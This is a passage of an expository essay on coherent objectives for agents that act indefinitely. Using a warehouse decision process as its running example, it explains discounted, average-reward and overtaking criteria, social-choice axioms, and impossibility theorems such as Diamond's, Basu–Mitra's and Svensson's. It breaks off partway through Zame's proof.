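# Coherent objectives for agents with unbounded horizons

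## Reward streams, policies and what a coherent objective would be

In economics and computer science, an agent is anything that repeatedly chooses among actions, such as a person saving for old age, a government, or a program that controls a machine. Its objective is the standard for judging which ways of acting are better. The natural objective for an agent that works a known number of steps is the sum of what it achieves at each step, but this sum often has no useful value if the agent may work forever. Economists study this problem as intergenerational equity, and philosophers treat it as part of infinite ethics. Computer scientists encounter it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards.

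Companies already run learning agents with no planned end. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe two such agents. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its makers update it from users' responses in cycles of one and a half to two hours. Its objective scores each suggestion separately, which avoids summing rewards over an endless future. The ride-hailing company Lyft has a harder problem with its matching system, because each match moves a driver and changes which matches are possible later.

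### A warehouse as a decision process

Suppose a program runs a warehouse that has no closing date. Each morning it finds the shelves in one of two states, in order or in disarray. It then picks an action and receives a reward equal to the number of parcels shipped that day, in hundreds.

| State in the morning | Action | Reward | State next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Pack with care | 2 | In order |
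| In order | Rush | 3 | In disarray |
| In disarray | Pack anyway | 1 | In disarray |
| In disarray | Tidy | 0 | In order |

The table describes a small Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so how the shelves became disordered does not affect what happens next.

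A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in each situation. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, and this warehouse has four. Starting from orderly shelves, careful packing produces the reward stream (2, 2, 2, ...). Rushing and then never tidying produces (3, 1, 1, 1, ...), and alternating between rushing and tidying produces (3, 0, 3, 0, ...).

Chance complicates this only a little. If careful packing leaves the shelves in disarray one time in ten, a policy determines only the probabilities of the rewards. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) therefore takes the stream to be the sequence of expected rewards, one for each step. An agent that packs with care and tidies when it must then has the stream (2, 1.8, 1.82, 1.818, ...), which converges to 20/11. More generally, Jonsson explains that with finitely many states and actions, the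 stream of any stationary policy is a repeating pattern plus a remainder with a finite sum. Policies whose choices depend on the time step can produce streams with no pattern, and a ranking of all policies must cover those streams too.

Some researchers think the MDP is the wrong model for an agent that never stops learning. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a real agent can never return to a situation exactly as it was, and they let the next observation depend on the entire past. Their agent still collects a reward at every step, so the problem of ranking endless reward streams is the same.

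### What the rewards leave open

An objective needs a rule for comparing whole reward streams as well as a table of rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone connects it to a preference over policies. Two sets of numbers that lead to the same preferences express the same goal.

Technical papers tend to set that rule in their opening definitions, where it is easy to miss. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a discount factor γ in its definition of an MDP without an end. This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of reward at each further step, and its stated purpose is to make the infinite sum converge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, instead ranks policies by their average reward. The two rules can favor different plans for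 the warehouse. Careful packing is best by average reward, but if γ is below one half, the best plan from orderly shelves is to rush on the first day and never tidy again.

Even starting from rewards involves assumptions. Abel and Ho report a theorem by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a discounted sum of rewards can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference obeys the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time, called temporal γ-indifference.

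### Why adding up fails

An agent that packs with care in an orderly warehouse gets the reward stream (2, 2, 2, ...), and one that never tidies a disorderly warehouse gets (1, 1, 1, ...). The first ships twice as much every day. But their running totals, (2, 4, 6, ...) and (1, 2, 3, ...), both pass every finite bound, so in standard arithmetic both streams sum to +∞ and tie. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, likens the standard sum to a camera whose sensor has washed out in bright light.

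An agent with disorderly shelves can pack anyway, for daily rewards of (1, 1, 1, ...), or tidy on the first day and pack carefully afterwards, for (0, 2, 2, 2, ...). Tidying gives a higher running total from the third day, and the lead grows without limit. But both infinite-horizon totals are +∞, so an agent that maximises the total has no reason ever to tidy.

Other streams have no total at all, not even an infinite one. If the warehouse alternates between shipping a hundred parcels one day and taking a hundred back the next, its stream is (1, -1, 1, -1, ...) and its running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Pairing the terms from the start gives a total of 0, but setting the first term aside and pairing the rest gives 1. Ord discusses a worse case, 1 - 2 + 3 - 4 + ..., whose running totals of 1, -1, 2, -2, 3, -3 swing more and more widely. A cap on daily rewards would rule out that last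 series, but not the others, whose rewards all stay between -1 and 2.

### An end at an unknown date

Every warehouse eventually closes, but unless the closing date is known, the agent still faces an endless stream of rewards, with later rewards less likely to arrive. Suppose the business has a one in a thousand chance of closing each night. It will last a thousand days on average, and its expected total reward is finite. But no day is certain to be the last, so the policy has to cover even day 10,000, which the warehouse has about one chance in 22,000 of reaching.

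The expected total can still be infinite, and Ord lists three ways this can happen. The first is any chance, however small, that the end never comes. The second is a risk of ending that declines over time. If the chance of reaching day t is 1/t, the warehouse is certain to close eventually, but the expected number of days is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is infinite, so an agent that ships 200 parcels a day again ties with one that ships 100. The third is uncertainty about a constant risk. A known nightly risk h gives an expected life of 1/h days, but if h is uniformly distributed between zero and some upper limit, the average of 1/h is infinite because very small values of h dominate it.

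Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, find the same boundary when the stream is the welfare of successive human generations. They take extinction to be inevitable, if only because the sun will grow too hot for life on Earth, and weight each generation's welfare by the probability that it comes to exist. Their construction works if and only if survival probabilities fall fast enough for the expected number of people who ever live to be finite. It also makes the large assumption that human action barely affects the risk of extinction. The equivalent assumption would not hold for a warehouse agent whose choices could bankrupt the business.

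### Four grades of coherence

People ask for a "coherent" objective and mean quite different things by it. The weakest demand is that the ranking contain no cycles: if A is better than B and B better than C, then C must not be better than A. Sensible-looking rules can fail even this. Take the rule that a stream is better if it has the higher reward on more than half of all days, and apply it to three repeating streams:

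- A = (3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, ...)
- B = (2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, ...)
- C = (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, ...)

A beats B on two days out of three, B beats C on two out of three, and C beats A on two out of three. An agent that followed the rule could switch plans in a circle forever, counting each switch as an improvement.

A stronger requirement is completeness, which means that any two streams can be compared. Jonsson's example, adapted here to the warehouse, shows that a rule can be free of cycles and still be incomplete. One lorry schedule brings a reward of 2 on every odd day: (2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The other brings 1 on the first day and then 2 on every even day: (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...). The first schedule's running total is 1 higher on odd days and 1 lower on even days. Under the overtaking criterion, a schedule is at least as good as another if its running total eventually stays level or ahead. Neither schedule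 meets this condition, so the criterion doesn't rank them, even as equals. Bowling and Elelimy accept similar incompleteness in their own proposal, which scores an agent by how much it would have gained from changing its policy in the situations it actually met. Two agents meet different situations, so the scores give at best a partial ordering.

Besides completeness, engineers usually want a real number for each stream, higher for better, so that an algorithm has something to maximise. A ranking can be complete and free of cycles without being representable this way. For example, suppose we rank streams of the form (a, b, b, b, ...), where a and b can be any real numbers, by b, using a only to break ties. This ranking compares every pair of streams. But to represent it with real numbers, we would need a separate interval of the number line for each value of b, to make room for the different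 values of a. There are uncountably many values of b, and only countably many non-overlapping intervals can fit on the line.

The ranking must also be one that someone can write down and compute with. Mathematicians can prove that a ranking exists without being able to specify one, so Pivato and Fleurbaey's survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) separates existence results from constructibility results. Jonsson notes that no explicit definition can give a ranking that responds to every improvement, treats all times alike and compares every pair of streams, even when the only rewards are 0 and 1. Ord calls the complete rankings that do exist "ineffable" because they rest on the axiom of choice, a principle that guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without describing them.

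A ranking can meet this last demand without meeting the others. The overtaking criterion, for example, can be stated in one line but is incomplete. A ranking with a written definition may also be impossible to compute, since we can't tell from a million days of records which of two running totals will stay ahead. The comparison is feasible for stationary policies in a known, finite MDP, because their reward streams settle into repeating patterns.

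### Whether a best policy exists

An objective can rank every plan and still leave the agent without a best one. Peter Vallentyne gives the standard case in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001). An agent faces an endless sequence of steps. At step n it can take n units of value and receive nothing afterward, or it can postpone. The plan that stops at step n has a total value of n, and the plan that never stops has a total of zero. These totals are finite and easy to compute, but each stopping plan is worse than the next one, so there is no best plan. An agent that reasons one step at a time will always postpone and end with nothing.

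Vallentyne's solution is to judge whole strategies instead of single acts and to settle for one that is good enough. If ten units are enough, any plan that stops at step 10 or later is acceptable, but never stopping is not.

The lorry schedules also leave the agent without a best policy under the overtaking criterion, but for a different reason: there are only two schedules, and the criterion fails to compare them. Whether either schedule is optimal then depends on the definition. Neither is optimal under Jonsson's definition, which requires a policy to be at least as good as every alternative. Both are optimal under the weaker definition used in some of the literature on economic growth, which requires only that no alternative be better.

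### Two readings of a stream

The mathematics does not fix what the numbers in a stream measure. Jonsson interprets them as either payouts to one consumer who lives forever or the utilities of future generations. Researchers have moved between these interpretations rather freely. According to Chichilnisky and colleagues, the economist Tjalling Koopmans was concerned mainly with an individual consumer in his 1960 paper, which set out axioms for ranking endless streams. Kenneth Arrow later used that paper to argue for discounting the welfare of future generations.

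If the weight on each year falls by 2 per cent a year, anything 35 years away counts for about half. In the warehouse example, a parcel shipped in 35 years would count for about half as much as one shipped today. The owner may simply prefer early revenue, and at worst this weighting makes for a poor business plan. When the same weights are applied to the welfare of successive people, a life that begins in 35 years counts for about half as much as an otherwise identical life that begins now. Chichilnisky and colleagues regard that as discrimination by date of birth, whereas Arrow, by their account, accepted the argument for discounting, perhaps reluctantly.

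The kind of agent does not determine which reading applies. If the warehouse's reward also counted injuries to staff, and the staff changed over the decades, the 2 per cent would determine how much a future worker's broken arm counts relative to a present worker's.

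## List the demands on the ranking and find which conflict

Economists write each demand on a ranking as an axiom, a condition precise enough to check against any proposed rule. Most of the definitions below follow *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014). In them, u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, ...) and v = (v₁, v₂, v₃, ...) are reward streams. The notation u ≻ v means that u is better than v, u ~ v means that they are equally good, and u ≽ v means that u is at least as good as v. Unless stated otherwise, the ranking is transitive, meaning that if u ≽ v and v ≽ w, then u ≽ w.

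### Responding to improvements

The Pareto axiom requires u ≻ v whenever uₜ ≥ vₜ at every time t and uₜ > vₜ at at least one time. So (3, 2, 2, 2, ...) must rank above (2, 2, 2, 2, ...). An agent whose objective satisfies this axiom never passes up a gain that requires no loss at any other time, even if the gain is a hundred extra parcels on a single day of an endless run.

Weak Pareto requires u ≻ v only when u is higher at every time. If u is never lower but sometimes equal, the axiom requires only u ≽ v. This puts (3, 3, 3, ...) above (2, 2, 2, ...) but permits a tie between the two streams in the previous example, so an agent might ignore an improvement that leaves even one day unchanged. The axiom is still demanding, because it applies even when the daily gain shrinks towards zero. For example, (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ...) must rank above (0, 0, 0, ...). A rule that ranks streams only by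 their greatest lower bound violates this, because both bounds are zero and the streams tie.

### Treating times alike

Anonymity requires u ~ v whenever v is u with the rewards at two times swapped. So (3, 0, 2, 2, ...) and (0, 3, 2, 2, ...) are equally good, and repeated swaps extend this to any rearrangement of the rewards at finitely many times. For the warehouse agent, shipping 300 parcels today and none on a day forty years from now must count the same as the reverse. Economists use the axiom to express Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey's view that the date of a person's welfare does not affect its value.

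Pareto and anonymity are each easy to satisfy alone. An objective that gives every stream the same score is anonymous, though useless, as Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) point out in *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*. The discounted sum satisfies Pareto but fails anonymity, because it values (1, 0, 0, ...) at 1 and (0, 1, 0, ...) at only γ.

### Comparing every pair, without jumps

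Completeness requires u ≽ v or v ≽ u for every pair of streams, including the two lorry schedules that the overtaking criterion leaves unranked.

Continuity requires that small changes in a stream don't make its position in the ranking jump. The size of a change is usually measured by the sup distance, which is the largest gap between two streams at any one time (or, if there is no largest gap, the least number that no gap exceeds). If a sequence of streams approaches u in this distance, and every stream in the sequence is at least as good as v, then u must be at least as good as v. Likewise, if every stream in the sequence is at most as good as v, then u must be at most as good as v.

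The overtaking criterion fails this test. It ranks (ε, ε, ε, ...) above (1, 0, 0, ...) for every positive ε, because the running total eventually passes 1, but ranks it below when ε = 0. In the warehouse, any permanent daily gain would outweigh a one-off gain of 100 parcels, so an error of a thousandth of a parcel in a daily forecast could determine which of two plans ranks higher. Under a complete and continuous ranking, a strict preference stays the same if the errors in the forecast rewards are small enough.

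### Ignoring what two plans share

Stationarity requires that adding the same first reward to two streams leaves their ranking unchanged. If (c, u) is the stream that starts with reward c and continues with u, then (c, u) ≽ (c, v) exactly when u ≽ v. For example, if careful packing, (2, 2, 2, ...), ranks higher than rushing, (3, 1, 1, 1, ...), it must still rank higher when a day with reward 2 is added to the start of both plans. The agent can therefore ignore any opening stretch that its options share when comparing them.

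*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) discusses a rule that scores a stream by a weighted average of its lowest and highest levels. Under this rule, removing a level that two streams share can change how they rank. With equal weights, (0, 1, 2, 2, ...) and (0, 2, 2, 2, ...) tie at 1, because both range from 0 to 2. Without the shared initial 0, they score 1.5 and 2.

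Another axiom requires that adding the same stream to two others leave their ranking unchanged. For any stream w, u ≽ v exactly when u + w ≽ v + w, where the sums are taken day by day. For example, suppose a second depot ships some number of parcels each day whatever the agent does. Counting those parcels in the reward should not change which plan is best. Lauwers presents a restricted form, for streams that agree from some time on, and interprets it to mean that the zero point of each period's scale is arbitrary.

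The limit inferior, the lowest level that a stream keeps returning to or approaching, breaks the rule. It scores both (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) at 0. Adding (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) to both gives (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) and (0, 2, 0, 2, ...), which score 1 and 0. An agent with this objective could change its plan because of deliveries it can't influence.

### Why anonymity stops at finite swaps

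If all times are to count equally, it seems natural to allow rearrangements that move infinitely many rewards at once. *Intergenerational equity, efficiency, and constructibility* (Lauwers, 2010) gives a short example of why this goes too far. Suppose the days form a line that is endless in both directions, with the odd days running off to the left and the even days to the right (..., 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, ...). Each odd day has a reward of 0 and each even day a reward of 1. Moving every reward one place to the left raises day 1's reward from 0 to 1 and leaves every other day's reward unchanged. A ranking that ignores such rearrangements must therefore treat the two sequences as equally good, even though the second is better on one day and worse on none.

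| Day | ... | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (u) | ... | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| After (v) | ... | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |

In calendar order, the rewards are u = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and v = (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). v is a rearrangement of the rewards in u, with none added or lost, but it is better on day 1 and no worse on any other day. Anonymity for all rearrangements therefore makes u and v equally good, but Pareto makes v better.

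Requiring only weak Pareto doesn't remove the conflict. If the rewards rise all the way along the same line (..., 1/5, 1/3, 1, 3/2, 7/4, 11/6, ...), the same move makes every day better. Another problem with unrestricted anonymity is that, when rewards are only 0 or 1, it ranks a warehouse that ships on 99 days in every 100 equal to one that ships on 1 day in every 100. Each has infinitely many good days and infinitely many bad ones, so some rearrangement turns one stream into the other.

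Rearranging finitely many rewards can't create a gain, because their total stays the same. More generally, Lauwers proves that a rearrangement is compatible with Pareto exactly when it splits into separate finite cycles. But we can't allow all such rearrangements, because combining two of them can violate Pareto. Exchanging days 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and so on is compatible with Pareto, and so is exchanging days 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Doing one set of exchanges after the other produces the endless shift in the table.

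A middle position, fixed-step anonymity, allows infinitely many moves as long as each reward stays within its own block of days, with all blocks the same length. This is compatible with Pareto, but Lauwers's survey shows that it is not compatible with Pareto and stationarity together:

- Swaps within pairs tie (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) with (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), and a single swap ties it with (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). So the last two streams tie with each other.
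- Both of them begin with 0. Stationarity lets us remove it, so (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) ties with (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...).
- Since (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) also ties with (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), we get a tie between (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The first is better on day 1 and never worse, so Pareto forbids the tie.

For these reasons, "anonymity" without further qualification usually means finite swaps only, and it does so here.

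### Diamond's theorem

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied continuity under two notions of closeness. Under the first, the product topology, two streams are close if they nearly agree over a long opening stretch, whatever happens later. Continuity in this sense conflicts with anonymity and Pareto. Anonymity makes the streams (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, 0, ...), ... all equally good. These streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...), because their openings contain only zeros for longer and longer. Continuity therefore makes (0, 0, 0, ...) equally good as well, which contradicts Pareto. The conflict is unsurprising, because a notion of closeness that neglects the far future already builds in impatience.

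The conflict remains under the sup distance, which has no such bias. The quick argument fails there, because a stream with a single reward of 1 stays at distance 1 from the zero stream however late the reward comes. But Diamond's theorem, which he credited to the economist Menahem Yaari, shows that when rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, no complete ranking of streams satisfies Pareto, anonymity and continuity in the sup distance.

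One way to prove Diamond's theorem is to represent the ranking with numbers. Any stream u can be compared with the constant streams (c, c, c, ...). By Pareto, u is no better than constant 1 and no worse than constant 0, so as c rises from 0 to 1, continuity guarantees that some constant stream ties with u. There is only one tie, because Pareto makes a higher constant strictly better. Let W(u) be the value of c at the tie. W assigns every stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams, so every complete, continuous ranking that satisfies Pareto is representable. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no representable ranking can satisfy both Pareto and anonymity, and Diamond's theorem follows.

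Their result matters because continuity is the easiest of Diamond's demands to dispute. Lauwers calls it a technical condition and notes that it depends on how we measure the distance between streams. If we count any two different streams as far apart, every ranking is continuous, so the demand rules none out.

*Continuity and Egalitarianism in the Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues, 2007) shows that continuity in the sup distance also conflicts with weak Pareto if we like evenness, or at least don't mind it. Suppose we start with (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...), whose total is 2, and share the rewards of the first n days equally among those days. Given our attitude to evenness, this makes the stream no worse. But each of those days now gets less than 2/n, so the stream approaches (0, 0, 0, ...) as n grows. By continuity, the zero stream is then at least as good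 as the one we started with, but by weak Pareto it is worse.

Hara and colleagues also describe a ranking that keeps completeness, continuity and anonymity but is not transitive. It ranks u above v only if u is higher by at least some fixed margin at every time, and treats all other pairs as ties. The stream (2, 2, 2, ...) ties with (1, 2, 1, 1, ...), which ties with (1, 1, 1, ...), yet the first is better than the last. An agent willing to accept any equally good exchange could therefore go from all twos to all ones in two steps.

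### The Basu–Mitra theorem

Basu and Mitra kept Pareto and anonymity but dropped continuity. They proved that if each time has at least two possible reward levels, no function W that assigns a real number to every stream can satisfy both axioms. This holds even if W is allowed to be discontinuous or uncomputable.

The proof uses only streams of ones and zeros, where a one is a good day and a zero is a bad day. Suppose a suitable W exists. Then we can construct uncountably many non-overlapping intervals between its values, which is impossible because the number line can hold only countably many.

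First, we can list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, and so on, for example in order of denominator: 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, and so on. Day n belongs to qₙ.

Second, we build two streams for each real number z between 0 and 1. The stream a(z) has a reward of 1 on day n if qₙ < z, and 0 otherwise. The stream b(z) is the same except that the first 0 becomes a 1. Since b(z) is better on one day and otherwise equal, Pareto gives W(a(z)) < W(b(z)). These two values are the ends of an interval, which we call the interval of z.

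Third, we compare b(z) with a(s), where s is larger than z. There are infinitely many fractions from z up to s, and on each of their days a(s) has a 1 where a(z) has a 0. The only difference between b(z) and a(z) is that b(z) has one extra 1, on the day of some fraction q. If q is below s, a(s) has a 1 on that day too. In that case a(s) is never worse than b(z) and is better on infinitely many days, so by Pareto it is better overall.

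If q is s or higher, b(z) has a 1 on a day when a(s) has a 0, so Pareto doesn't apply directly. But anonymity lets us swap that day's reward in b(z) with the reward on a day whose fraction lies between z and s. The swapped stream is as good as b(z). Its daily reward is never higher than that of a(s), and is lower on infinitely many days. The table shows the swap for z = 0.4 and s = 0.45, where the extra 1 moves from day 1 to day 7.

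| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | ... | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | ... | 3/7 |
| a(0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ... | 0 |
| b(0.4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ... | 0 |
| b(0.4) after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ... | 0 |
| a(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ... | 1 |

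After the swap the last two streams agree until day 14, when a(0.45) moves ahead.

Either way, W(b(z)) < W(a(s)) whenever z < s, so the interval of z ends before the interval of s begins, and no two intervals overlap.

Finally, every interval on the number line contains a rational number, so we can pick one from each interval. Since the intervals don't overlap, different values of z get different rationals. But there are uncountably many real numbers between 0 and 1 and only countably many rationals, so the function W cannot exist.

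### What the theorem rules out

Two reward levels are enough for the argument, so an engineer can't avoid the problem by capping or rounding the rewards. Replacing the sum with a different formula doesn't help either, because the proof makes no assumption about how W works.

Requiring a numerical objective to match only the comparisons that an incomplete ranking settles does not help either. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no numerical objective preserves the overtaking criterion. The same streams show why, because a(s) has infinitely many good days that b(z) lacks and b(z) has only one that a(s) lacks, so a(s) overtakes b(z) without any swap.

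Pareto and anonymity are compatible despite the theorem. A simple rule called the Suppes–Sen grading principle satisfies both. It counts u as at least as good as v if some finite rearrangement of u is nowhere below v. This ranks (0, 3, 2, 2, ...) above (2, 0, 2, 2, ...), because moving the 3 to the front gives (3, 0, 2, 2, ...). But the rule is far from complete. For example, it can't compare (3, 0, 2, 2, ...) with (1, 1, 2, 2, ...). Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties also exist, but nobody can write one down.

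A numerical objective may also exist for a smaller collection of streams. The proof needs uncountably many, but an agent restricted to the warehouse's four stationary policies has only four to compare from any starting state, and any complete ranking of those can be numbered from the worst up. This restriction matters, because an agent that can freely choose a good or bad action every day, with no lasting effects, can produce every stream of ones and zeros. That agent's best plan is still obvious, since a good action every day is better than any other plan by Pareto. The lack of a numerical objective becomes a practical problem when the agent has to compare plans that are each better at some times and worse at others.

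### Weakening Pareto until a number exists

An objective could still be numerical and anonymous if it ignored some improvements. Economists have worked out fairly exactly how many it must ignore, which depends on how much of the future has to improve and sometimes on which reward levels are possible.

The proof needs only a small change to extend the ban to improvements at infinitely many times. Instead of a single 1, it adds a 1 to a(z) on each day in a sequence whose fractions fall towards z. For any s larger than z, only finitely many of those fractions are s or higher, so finitely many swaps are still enough. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, go further by replacing each day with a block of days. Block n ends on day n!, the product of the numbers from 1 to n, so it makes up a share 1 − 1/n of the days up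 to then. Each improvement then covers nearly all of the days up to certain dates, and the impossibility still holds.

Those improvements have an upper density of 1, so the share of improved days keeps returning arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, though it may fall sharply in between. Lower density measures how low the share keeps falling, and a 2019 theorem by the economist Henrik Petri depends on that measure.

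Petri showed that an anonymous numerical objective can respond to every improvement of positive lower density if and only if there are finitely many reward levels. Finitely many levels help because they guarantee a smallest possible gain. If improvements occur on at least a tenth of all days in the long run, the long-run average rises by at least a tenth of that gain. Dubey and colleagues found the same condition for density-one Pareto, where the share of improved days must approach 100 per cent.

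| Times that must improve, with none getting worse | When an anonymous numerical objective can respond |
|---|---|
| At least one | Never, given two or more reward levels |
| Infinitely many | Never, given two or more reward levels |
| A set of positive upper density | Never, given two or more reward levels |
| A set of positive lower density | Only with finitely many reward levels |
| A set of density one | Only with finitely many reward levels |
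| All but finitely many | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |
| Every time (weak Pareto) | Only if the levels contain no copy of the integers |

A "copy of the integers" is a set of levels with the same order as ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., so it has no lowest or highest member. The whole numbers from 0 upwards contain no such set, because any collection of them has a lowest member. Every interval of real numbers contains one. The rewards that rose all the way along the two-way line of days also contained one, which is why shifting them could improve every day at once.

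In 2007, Basu and Mitra gave a simple objective for streams of whole-number rewards from 0 upwards, which scores each stream by its lowest reward. Swapping rewards between days doesn't change the lowest reward, and improving every day raises it by at least 1. But the rule ties (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) with (0, 9, 9, 9, ...), even though the second stream is better on every day after the first.

Dubey and Laguzzi construct an objective that separates these two. It first compares the number of days at the lowest level, preferring fewer. If the counts are equal, it moves to the next level up, and it stops at the first level that occurs infinitely often. It responds whenever all but finitely many days improve, satisfies stationarity, and is unaffected by any rearrangement of the days, even an infinite one.

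The rule would still be a poor objective for the warehouse. From disorderly shelves, tidying gives (0, 2, 2, 2, ...) and packing anyway gives (1, 1, 1, ...). The rule ranks never tidying above tidying, because tidying adds a day at level 0. It also ties (0, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 9, 0, 9, ...), since both have infinitely many zeros.

### Three familiar rules against the demands

The table below assumes bounded rewards. "Average reward" means the limit inferior of the running averages, which gives every stream a score even if those averages don't converge.

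That convention causes one of the failures. A stream that alternates between runs of zeros and runs of ones, each run ten times as long as the last, has a running average that swings between about 0.09 and 0.91. It therefore scores 0.09 and loses to a constant 0.5. Adding a third stream to both, with a 1 wherever the first has a 0 and a 0 wherever it has a 1, reverses the ranking, because the first becomes a constant 1 while the constant 0.5 becomes a stream that scores about 0.59.

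| Demand | Discounted sum | Average reward | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak Pareto | Yes | Only if reward levels are a fixed distance apart | Yes |
| Anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuity (sup distance) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stationarity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by adding the same stream | Yes | Only if the running averages settle | Yes |
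| One real number per stream | Yes | Yes | No |

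## Check whether the ranking can be written down and computed

The overtaking criterion satisfies Pareto and anonymity but leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Svensson's 1980 theorem guarantees that a complete, transitive ranking satisfying both axioms exists, but his proof gives no way to find out how it ranks those pairs.

### Svensson's theorem

In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) sketches the proof. It starts from the Suppes–Sen grading principle, which compares streams after finite rearrangements. Szpilrajn's 1930 lemma then extends this partial ranking to all pairs of streams without reversing any strict preference.

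We extend the ranking by deciding open pairs one at a time. Suppose we put (3, 0, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 2, 2, ...), a pair that the grading principle leaves open. By transitivity, (4, 0, 2, 2, ...) must then rank above (1, 1/2, 2, 2, ...), another pair that was open. The decision can't create a cycle, because that would require (1, 1, 2, 2, ...) to have already ranked at least as high as (3, 0, 2, 2, ...). We can therefore move on to the next open pair.

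We could just as well have put the second stream higher. Svensson's theorem therefore gives a vast number of complete rankings, and for every pair of streams that the grading principle leaves open, some of these rankings put one stream higher and some put the other higher.

### The axiom of choice

There are uncountably many open pairs, so we can't list them all and settle them one after another. The proof of Szpilrajn's lemma instead uses the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each set.

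We don't need the axiom of choice when we have a rule for picking. For example, we can pick the smallest number from any set of positive whole numbers. But suppose we group all streams of zeros and ones so that two streams are in the same group if they differ on only finitely many days, and we want to pick one stream from each group. We can't pick the stream with the fewest ones, because in most groups every stream has infinitely many. We also can't pick the first stream in dictionary order, because in those groups changing a 1 to a 0 always gives an earlier stream in the same group. The axiom of choice guarantees that a selection exists even when we have no rule for making it.

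Most mathematics needs only a much weaker axiom, dependent choice, which allows an endless sequence of choices, each of which may depend on the one before. Zame notes that this is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis, including the proof that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. Dependent choice isn't strong enough to settle the open pairs one at a time, because a sequence has only countably many steps.

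Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes another way to get a complete ranking, which makes the arbitrary decisions easier to see. It uses a free ultrafilter, which sorts all sets of days into "large" and "small" under four rules:

- Of any set of days and the set of all other days, exactly one is large.
- Finite sets are small.
- The days that two large sets have in common form a large set.
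- Any set that contains a large set is large.

One stream counts as at least as good as another if its running total is level or ahead on a set of days that the ultrafilter counts as large. The first lorry schedule, (2, 0, 2, 0, ...), is ahead of the second, (1, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...), on odd days and behind on even days. An ultrafilter must count either the odd days or the even days as large, so it ranks the schedules, but nothing about the deliveries determines which is better. Nobody can describe a free ultrafilter, so if the definition of an objective includes "fix a free ultrafilter" or "extend by Zorn's lemma" (which is equivalent to the axiom of choice), no one can tell how it ranks some of the options.

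In 2003 the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that no construction would avoid the axiom of choice, and Zame and Lauwers confirmed this by quite different methods.

### Zame's proof with random streams

Suppose we create two streams of rewards by tossing two fair coins every day, one for each stream, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Zame proves that if the ranking is complete and satisfies Pareto and anonymity, there is no well-defined probability that the first stream is better, because the set of pairs in which it is better is non-measurable.

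The proof assumes that the probability exists and derives a contradiction. It uses the Hewitt–Savage 0–1 law, which applies to infinite sequences of independent draws from one distribution. Under this law, an event has probability 0 or 1 if reordering finitely many draws never affects whether it occurs.

1. Hold the second stream fixed. By anonymity, reordering finitely many rewards in the first stream doesn't change whether it is better, so it is better with probability 0 or 1.
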